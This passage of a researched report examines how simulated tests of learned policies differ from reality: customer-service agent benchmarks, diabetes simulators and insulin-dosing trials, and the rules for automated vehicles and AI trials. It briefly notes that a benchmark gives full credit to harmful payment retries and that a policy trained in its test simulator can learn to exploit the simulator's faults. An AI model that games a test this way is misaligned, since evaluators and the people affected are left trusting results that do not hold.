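Zhou, Yuan and colleagues also tried domain randomisation. They trained a small model on disturbed requests, tool lists and descriptions, but never on tool errors. Compared with the same model trained on clean examples, it closed about a quarter of the reward gap and about a quarter of the transition gap. The second result surprised the researchers, who think the training made the model more likely to try again after an error.

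For safety, the kind of failure matters more than the total. After a tool error, the model trained on clean examples failed 808 times, giving up in 380 cases and making a wrong call in 428. The model with randomised training failed only 702 times but made about 462 wrong calls. By that measure it was slightly more dangerous, because a wrong call may cancel somebody else's order, whereas giving up leaves a customer waiting.

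The benchmark gives full credit to a model that repeats the right call after a timeout. On a real payment system, that retry can make the payment twice, because a timeout may mean that the payment went through and only the confirmation was lost. The benchmark can't show this harm because its software intercepts the first call before it takes effect. A common remedy is to give each payment a unique number, so that the payment system ignores a duplicate.

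### Simulated customers and real ones

The benchmark τ-bench tests customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. A language model plays the customer, following written instructions, and a program checks whether the final database matches the expected one. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer instead. They covered all 165 tasks, with about three conversations per task. The agent they dealt with was also tested with 31 simulated customers.

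The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks when the customers were people. Most general-purpose language models were easier customers, and the agent succeeded in 77.8% of the tasks with the easiest one. A developer who relied on that simulator would expect the agent to fail in 22.2% of tasks, instead of the 36.4% it failed with people.

The simulated customers were too cooperative. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29% for people. Simulators also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at once, while people waited to be asked, and simulators were less likely to accuse the agent when a conversation went badly. These differences probably explain much of the higher success rate, but the researchers didn't vary them one at a time.

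Making a simulator more human was difficult. In a small test on 50 tasks, a prompt based on the study's findings moved some of the simulator's habits closer to people's, but overall similarity fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index, on which people compared with other people score 92.7. The agent succeeded less often with four models built to imitate users or human-like behaviour than with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' poor instruction-following, so a simulator that makes the agent fail more often isn't necessarily more realistic.

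In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested a different agent, GPT-4o, on 18 of the shop tasks with people recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent had already attempted each task five times with a simulated customer, and they chose three tasks at each success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). With American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the tasks it had always failed in simulation, but in only 39% of attempts at the tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation.

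Part of the first difference is a selection effect. A task with a true simulated success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the "impossible" tasks failed every time by chance. The average success rates were close, at 50% in simulation (by design) and 45.2% with Americans, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. A developer who compared only the averages would have thought the simulator was fairly good.

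An agent's success rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

Testing with simulated customers can also hide differences in failure rates between groups of users. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% for the first group and 33.4% for the second, though the 33.4% figure comes from only 22 participants. Differences between countries were small and could be due to chance.

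### Who decides whether the task succeeded?

The automatic score in τ-bench often differed from the judgments of the people who took part in the conversations. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that participants considered 70.6% of the conversations scored as failures to be successful, and a third of those scored as successes to be failures or only partial successes. Using GPT-5.1 as the judge introduced other errors. It rated the agent as much more human-like than participants did, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

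Participants can also be wrong, since a customer may be happy with a refund that the shop's rules forbid. Later audits also found mistakes in the benchmark's tasks and scoring. A developer needs the customer's opinion, the database check and a separate count of broken rules, because a harmful action can pass any one of these checks.

The researchers suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then testing them with real people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. SureSim's correction can then combine the two sets of results. Suppose an agent succeeds in 78% of 1,000 simulated tasks. On 50 of those tasks, chosen at random, it succeeds 39 times with the simulator and 32 times with people. That 14-point gap lowers the estimate to 64%. This estimate holds only for people like those in the sample, and only as long as customers behave the same way.

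### The diabetes simulator that replaced animal tests

Patient simulators can have a stronger scientific basis, because some parts of the body are understood well enough to describe with equations. The best-known example models type 1 diabetes, in which the body produces too little insulin. Researchers use it to test the artificial pancreas, in which a control program connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted this simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padova, as a substitute for animal trials of such programs.

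*In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (2026) describes a simulator that uses equations to follow glucose through the stomach, gut and blood, and a linked model to follow insulin. It also simulates errors in the sensor and pump. The developers created 300 virtual patients, a third of them children and a third adolescents, by drawing the equations' parameters from distributions that describe real patients. Varying the simulated bodies in this way is much like varying the floors in domain randomisation.

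Simulating a patient's day takes less than two seconds, so researchers can test events that are rare in a clinic or would be unethical to cause there. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* gives the examples of lost sensor data, large calibration errors and meals that the patient forgot to announce. But *Diabetes Technology* warns that good results in the simulator don't guarantee good results in people. The simulator is most useful for eliminating bad control programs before anyone uses them.

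The FDA's decision removed the animal stage but left the human trials in place. According to *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* (2018), nobody had used animals to design these control programs since that decision. Some researchers still see a need for animal tests. *Validation in diabetic rats of a fully automated insulin delivery system* (2025) argues that no set of simulated scenarios can include every disturbance in a real test.

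*Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* (2026) explains that the 2008 and 2013 versions of the FDA-accepted simulator left out how real patients' response to insulin changes over the day. The same meal therefore produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. All 300 virtual patients shared this error, so testing on more of them couldn't have revealed it. A 2017 version added the daily changes, but *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* used a commercial version without them. A report that a policy was tested on the simulator is therefore incomplete unless it names the version.

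Researchers now use this simulator for reinforcement learning as well. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) tests a learned insulin controller on 20 virtual patients from an open-source copy of it. The test is a reasonable step before a human trial. But a controller that harms none of 20 virtual patients could still harm up to 14% of the virtual population, at 95% confidence, by the exact form of the rule of three.

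### An insulin policy from hospital records to patients

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained a policy in simulation to recommend insulin doses for people in hospital with type 2 diabetes, then used it with real patients. The simulation used a patient model, a neural network that had learned from inpatient records how blood sugar changes after each dose. The full dataset covered 12,981 people.

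On records from a different source than its training data, the model's predictions were off by 2.28 millimoles per litre on average. The target range is 3.9 to 10.0, so when the model predicts 6.0, an average error could mean the real value is 3.7, which is too low. The reward also gave every value below about 3.9 the same lowest score, so a mild low counted as much as a life-threatening one.

Training probably limited the damage from such errors by penalizing the policy for departing from the doses that doctors had given, which kept it close to treatments in the records. Wang and colleagues then tested the policy in four stages.

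| Stage | What it tested | Result | Who could overrule the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old records, 40 patients | Distance from an expert panel's doses | 1.18 units, against 1.46 for junior and 0.95 for senior doctors | Nobody needed to, since no patient received the doses |
| Old records from another hospital, 45 patients | Whether experts preferred its plans to the original doctors' plans, without knowing which was which | They chose the policy's plan in about 65% of comparisons | Nobody needed to |
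| Bedside review, 20 patients | Whether doctors would use its plans | They adopted 77.5% at the second review | The doctor, before treatment |
| Trial, 16 patients for up to five days | Blood sugar during treatment | The daily average fell from 11.1 to 8.6 | The treating doctor, who confirmed doses twice a day |

The stages that used old records measured whether experts agreed with the policy's decisions or approved of them. This can expose a reckless policy, but it can't show what would have happened to the patients under that policy, and it misses any mistake the experts share.

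The researchers excluded pregnant women, patients awaiting surgery and those with acute complications from the trial. The hospital provided standard meals, and staff measured blood sugar seven times a day. None of the 16 patients had severely low blood sugar, but with so few patients, the true rate could still be as high as 17%.

The improvement in blood sugar is hard to credit to the policy, because the trial had no comparison group. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed that dosing by doctors would lower the average by about 2.5, and they observed the same drop with the policy. The doctors also rejected about 10% of the policy's recommendations, possibly the most dangerous ones, so the trial tested the policy and the doctors together.

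In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) provide the missing comparison for a related system from the same hospital group. They randomly assigned 149 patients in three hospitals to the system or to senior doctors. Patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target range with the system and 73.6% with the doctors. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points, which met the trial's requirement that the system be no more than 6 points worse. Recruitment began before Wang and colleagues' trial, so this was a parallel test of a similar idea.

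Here too a doctor reviewed every dose, and doctors adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations. Either the doses were nearly always good or the doctors had stopped looking closely, and the trial results don't show which. A hospital could find out by mixing deliberately wrong doses into old cases and counting how many the doctors catch, just as a vehicle's safety filter can be tested by sending it bad commands.

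Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, found seven randomised trials, none of which showed an increase in severe low blood sugar. Most evidence came from small, short studies. In one, a neural network controlled insulin pumps for six adults for a week. They were monitored remotely, but no one approved individual doses. The network imitated an established control program. In a check on earlier data, 99% of its small doses differed from the program's by less than 0.032 units, and none differed when blood sugar was already low.

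### Safeguards when an action can't be undone

Permission limits carry over well from physical machines because they don't depend on predicting what people will do. Removing an agent's delete tool stops it from deleting files that way, and a pump with a maximum dose can't exceed it. Liu and colleagues also recommend action shielding, in which a separate program checks each tool call before it runs. But software can repeat a small mistake very quickly. With a limit of $50 per refund, 10,000 wrong refunds overnight can still cost $500,000, so the agent also needs a limit on total refunds.

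Human approval can work better here than on a vehicle because an email, unlike a braking decision, can wait ten minutes. But a person who approves hundreds of harmless actions a day will probably miss a harmful one, so it makes sense to require approval mainly for expensive or permanent actions.

Starting with a small release also applies here, but the team has to measure its size by people and actions instead of machines, because a single agent can email the entire customer list in a minute. The first release might cover 50 customers, chosen to include different ages and ways of speaking, with a person checking each conversation before the team adds more customers.

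Emergency stops work less well for policies that treat patients or operate software than for those that drive vehicles. A warehouse vehicle is usually harmless once it has braked, but insulin keeps working for hours after the injection, even if the policy is switched off. Stopping all further insulin can also be dangerous, so the fallback should be a treatment plan that a doctor has already set, with more frequent glucose measurements and sugar within reach. Similarly, rolling back an agent's software doesn't undo the emails it has sent or the payments it has made.

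Safety filters that calculate the effect of a command have a similar limit. A filter can calculate where a vehicle will stop, but nobody has an equally reliable formula for predicting what a customer will do after bad advice. The filter can still enforce fixed rules, such as never sending one customer's address to another customer.

Teams can make up for some of this by adding delays and ways to undo actions. An outbox can hold each email for ten minutes, deleted files can go to a store that keeps them for 30 days, and a doctor can split a dose and take measurements between the parts. A delay helps only if someone or something checks the action before the delay ends. The team should also practise recovery before release by cancelling a queued email and restoring a deleted file on the real system.

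## Meeting the legal rules and technical standards

Staged tests produce much of the evidence that regulators require, but the rules for that evidence depend on the type of machine. Automated road vehicles have the most detailed rules on simulated tests, and those rules changed in 2026. Learned policies in aircraft, factories or power grids come under more general law, which gives much less detail on when to trust a simulator.

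### The 2026 UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules, adopted two texts on automated driving. They have the same technical requirements, according to AutoCrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS*, but Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they differ in legal force. UN Regulation No. 185, made under a 1958 treaty, binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan, South Korea and EU members, and they recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation was made under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country may choose to write into its own law.

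Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave the expected start as about a month after the vote, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. The official guidance on applying it will be adopted later, possibly in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

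Both texts cover systems that do all the driving within a stated operating domain, including those that may ask a person to take over. Manufacturers must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that the draft sets no numerical performance requirements. One provision, for example, forbids driving behaviour that causes a collision.

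Manufacturers write a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. One claim might be that a car stops for pedestrians at night. The argument would cover detecting the pedestrian, deciding to brake and stopping in time, with test results as evidence for each part. An assessor then judges whether the evidence supports the claim.

National practice will still vary. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's delegate told the UN working party that China's national rule would build on the draft and add more detailed provisions. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal safety standards must be specific and objective. A flexible safety case fits poorly with that requirement, and Sidley expects that the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations.

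### How the UN test method combines its evidence

DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), a French government paper, lists audits, simulation, track tests and tests in real conditions as the parts of the UN method. The 2026 rules also require monitoring after release. Each part can catch problems that the others miss.

1. Auditors check the manufacturer's safety management system, which covers how it finds hazards and approves changes over the vehicle's whole life.
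2. Simulated tests cover many combinations of conditions, including some that are too dangerous to stage.
3. Track tests expose the real vehicle to dummies and other staged hazards.
4. Road tests add real traffic, which no one has scripted.
5. After release, the manufacturer monitors the vehicles and reports significant safety events.

Assessors check whether the combined coverage of virtual, track and road tests supports the safety case, under a paragraph of Regulation No. 185 quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. Coverage is how fully the tests represent the situations in the operating domain, and the manufacturer must define a measure and a target for it. Foretellix, which sells software for this purpose, also says that miles driven are not evidence. That claim is stronger than anything in the paragraphs it quotes, and a long driving record would still help to estimate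 how often a car crashes.

If the tests are added together, a manufacturer could use simulated runs to cover situations missing from its road tests, but more simulated runs can't show that the simulator models those situations accurately. Two weeks before the vote, an amendment proposal addressed part of this problem. It would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

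According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, a proposal for the guidance document allows the authority's own confirmatory tests to be virtual too, as long as they stay within the simulator's scope. If the authority uses the manufacturer's simulator, its tests will have the same errors as the tests they are meant to confirm.

### EU approval cannot rest on simulation alone

In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding rules for fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area, drive a fixed route between two hubs, or park themselves.

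Simulation may support an approval, but the authority must still conduct or witness a minimum set of real tests, except those outside the operating domain. The vehicle must keep its lane for at least five minutes and avoid a dummy pedestrian that crosses its path at 5 kilometres per hour. It must cope with a stationary obstacle that becomes visible only when the car ahead swerves. It must also drive over a harmless object, such as a manhole lid, without braking harder than 5 metres per second squared, so a policy can't pass by braking for everything. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature, which makes it harder to tune a policy to the test.

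These tests can expose a bad policy, but they are far too few to measure rare harm. A footnote in the regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing directly that a system meets this limit with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles driving day and night would need 2.3 years. At 25 miles per hour, they would cover 750 million miles, nearly three times the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated for showing that vehicles match American drivers. An authority deciding before release therefore relies heavily on simulated results and arguments about them.

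The EU has also limited the number of vehicles on the road through its small-series scheme, which lets a manufacturer register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) explains that self-parking is the first use for which it has become appropriate to lift this limit. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) is a companion act on self-parking vehicles produced in unlimited numbers.

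Self-parking vehicles may not exceed 30 kilometres per hour and must avoid colliding with anything in or entering their path. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" at eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or near the top of a ramp. This object represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies its size. A reviewer should check whether the object is as small as a toddler sitting behind a parked car.

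### What a credibility assessment must contain

Before simulated results can support an EU approval, the manufacturer has to show that the simulator is credible for that purpose. The assessor first considers how severe the harm could be if a simulation model were wrong, and how much the model's results influence the driving system. Critical models need a full assessment, while some minor tools need none.

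The table condenses the regulation's requirements. The last column adds examples of simulator errors that each part can expose.

| Part of the assessment | What the manufacturer documents | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Every version of the simulator, its changes, and which version produced each result | Results from an outdated version |
| Team | Training and experience of the people who validate and use the simulator | Use of a model outside its limits |
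| Description | Purpose, assumptions, known limits and the acceptable difference from reality | A missing brake delay |
| Data | Recordings used for fitting and validation, with their quality and coverage | Logs that contain only gentle braking |
| Verification | Checks for software bugs, estimates of numerical error, and the inputs that affect results most | A collision bug or too long a time step |
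| Validation | Comparisons with real measurements, such as positions, speeds and detection rates | Too much grip between tyre and road |
| Uncertainty | How errors in the inputs, parameters and model structure affect the result | A near miss that counts as a safe stop |

The last part can change whether a simulated test counts as a pass. Suppose a self-parking car decelerates at between 5 and 7 metres per second squared in real braking tests, and the simulator uses 6. From 30 kilometres per hour, the simulated car stops in 5.8 metres, half a metre before a pedestrian. At a deceleration of 5, the real car would need 6.9 metres and would hit the pedestrian. The regulation requires safety margins that reflect such uncertainty. Here the simulated car would have to stop about 1.2 metres before the pedestrian, plus any allowance for delay or sensor error.

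The finished assessment defines the conditions in which simulated results may support an approval. For example, a simulator might qualify for dry and wet roads up to a certain speed, but not for snow. The manufacturer puts the evidence in a simulation handbook. It makes sense to start the handbook when simulated testing begins, because it is hard to reconstruct later which simulator version produced which result.

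The regulation sets no maximum simulator error and no minimum sim-to-real correlation, so the manufacturer proposes and justifies a threshold. The authority must assess the documents and may also carry out physical tests of the complete simulation tool.

None of the listed items shows whether the policy was trained in the same simulator used to test it, which would have given it the chance to learn to exploit that simulator's faults. A careful manufacturer would disclose whether the simulators were the same and add results from a second physics engine.

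### Stopping the vehicle and reporting what happened

Under EU rules, an automated vehicle must recognise when it is about to leave its operating domain, or when a fault prevents it from driving, and stop in the safest possible place. It should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared unless the fault is severe. Passengers must be able to request a stop. If the design includes a remote operator, that person may also request a stop but may not drive the vehicle.

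The UN rules have a similar requirement. AutoCrypt explains that if the system needs a person as a fallback, it must check that this person is ready before handing over control. If the person doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe and controlled state.

The EU's performance requirements do not mandate a separate monitor that can overrule the policy. The driving system diagnoses its own faults, so software that makes errors about the road could also fail to detect that it is unfit to drive. Adding an independent monitor strengthens a manufacturer's safety case.

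After approval, the manufacturer must report "without delay" any collision that causes serious damage or injures someone badly enough to need medical assistance. It has a month to report other urgent events that it needs to remedy, such as driving outside the operating domain. Once a year, it must show that the vehicles' safety in use is consistent with the assessment before release. This comes close to a legal check on the performance gap. The yearly figures must be rates per hour or per kilometre, so that an authority can compare them with the safety case.

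The United States has no federal safety standard specific to automated vehicles, but companies must report certain crashes. In 2026, the road-safety regulator NHTSA requested approval to continue this reporting for three more years, with fewer requirements and more focus on safety-critical information.

### Real-world trials under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates some trials directly. Article 60 lets developers test high-risk systems in real conditions before they go on sale. It covers the uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as safety components in the electricity supply. Cars and aircraft come mainly under their own EU laws.

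Suppose a company wants to try a simulation-trained policy that disconnects parts of a power grid to prevent a wider blackout. The national authority must first approve its testing plan, and in many cases the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. The trial may last six months and can be extended once, by up to six more. Participants normally have to give informed consent, and qualified people must oversee the test. If a serious incident occurs, the company has to report it, then reduce the danger or suspend the trial.

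For many policies, the hardest condition to meet is that people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. An operator can disregard a recommendation to cut power to a district. But if the policy cuts the power by itself, restoring it ten minutes later doesn't undo the harm to someone whose medical equipment shut off. The company could meet this condition by having the policy only make recommendations at first, much as in shadow mode.

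Under the original Act, most rules were to apply from 2 August 2026, with a further year for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for products. The proposed dates apply to the duties for selling and using a system, so a company planning a trial has to check the dates for Article 60 separately in the current consolidated text.

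### Aircraft, robots and other machinery

Aviation guidance fits simulation-trained policies less well than the driving rules do. The 2024 machine-learning guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, covers models that learn from fixed datasets and stay frozen after approval, but leaves reinforcement learning for later. A developer of a reinforcement-learning policy for an aircraft therefore has to agree on suitable evidence with the regulator case by case.

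The technical standard ASTM F3269 offers a way around part of this problem. It covers the runtime assurance described earlier, which lets developers base much of their proof of safety on simpler software instead of the neural network. The standard is voluntary unless an authority accepts or requires it for a particular aircraft.

The main EU law for the warehouse vehicle changes on 20 January 2027, when a new Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive. It requires a machine with self-evolving behaviour to stay within its defined task and movement space. An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning with such behaviour. The wording leaves room for dispute over whether these rules cover a policy that learned in simulation but no longer changes.

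The vehicle's design can make this dispute less important. If an ordinary laser scanner and brake controller protect people, and the learned policy only chooses routes and speeds within their limits, the policy doesn't perform the safety function. This design is easier to approve and, as the filter tests showed, easier to verify than one where the policy performs the safety function by deciding when to brake for a person.

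The technical standard ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, such as the warehouse vehicle, and ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots. Both concentrate on protective functions like stopping and detecting people. Neither has an equivalent of the credibility assessment in the EU driving rules, so a manufacturer that relies on simulated tests could use that assessment as a template.

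### What a recall can and cannot reveal

In December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling it backwards at an odd angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted how it would move. Waymo updated its fleet and filed a recall in February 2024.

Waymo attributed the collisions to its prediction software, not to its simulated testing. The simulator may have had no badly towed trucks or modelled them incorrectly, or the tests may never have included them. These possibilities call for different remedies, but a recall report has to describe the defect and its repair, not which earlier test should have caught it. Recalls are therefore poor evidence of how often simulators miss dangerous behaviour.

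### The regimes compared

| Regime | Does simulation count as evidence? | Are real tests compulsory? | Is an override required? | What must the operator or manufacturer report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185, expected in force from January 2027 | Yes, if credible | Yes, on track and road | Automatic move to a safe state | Significant safety events and monitoring results |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | Yes, but never alone | Yes, with the authority conducting or witnessing them | Automatic stop, and a stop at passengers' request | Serious collisions at once, other urgent events within a month, results every year |
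| US federal rules | No specific rule for automated driving | No approval test before sale | No specific rule for automated driving | Certain crashes, and safety defects |
| EU AI Act, Article 60 trials | No specific rule | The article permits real trials but doesn't require them | Human oversight and reversible decisions | Serious incidents |
| Aviation | Yes, as agreed with the authority | Flight tests for new aircraft types | Monitor and backup if the project uses ASTM F3269 | Events that endanger flight |
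| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | No specific rule | Depends on the machine and its risks | Emergency stop on most machines | Risks discovered after sale |

None of these regimes sets a general limit on how far a simulated failure rate may differ from the real one, and this is their largest gap. The driving rules do at least require manufacturers to examine the difference. For machinery and listed AI uses, a developer can present simulated results even though no standard method exists for judging the simulator. None of the regimes suits a policy that keeps learning after approval.

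### Would stricter rules make people safer?

One argument for stricter rules is that the driving rules let manufacturers propose their own coverage targets and acceptable simulator errors, even though they have a commercial interest in passing. An authority with few simulation experts may struggle to challenge their proposals. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the UN rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes them as a beginning, not the "definitive validation" of the technology. Work on revisions is under way, and GlobalAutoRegs lists the first meeting of a follow-up working group for 7 to 11 December 2026.

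Fixed requirements also have drawbacks. A test that suits a robotaxi may make no sense for a parking system, and manufacturers may tune their policies to a published threshold. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supports the UN draft's focus on performance over prescriptive requirements. Separate national tests would also add work. In University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), the safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir says that fragmented approaches have already caused confusion and extra work for developers. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked for comments on how the rule might affect innovation.

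Delay can also lead to deaths if the new system is safer than what it replaces. At the crash rates in the earlier study of Waymo (1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers), a one-year delay to a new fleet that would drive 100 million miles a year would mean 278 additional crashes. But this calculation assumes that the new policy is as good as the one in the study, which the approval has to establish. If the new policy's real rate were 6 crashes per million miles, releasing it a year earlier would cause 194 additional crashes.

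Some stricter requirements would cause little delay because manufacturers should already have most of the information. Regulators could require them to disclose whether they trained a policy in the same simulator they used to test it, to report the simulator's average error alongside its correlation, and to state after each serious crash whether their tests had included the situation. Requiring hundreds of millions of test miles before any release would be much harder to justify, because a cap on fleet size can limit the harm while manufacturers gather evidence. The EU's limit of 1,500 vehicles per type per year already works this way, although 1,500 robotaxis in one city could still expose many people to the same fault.
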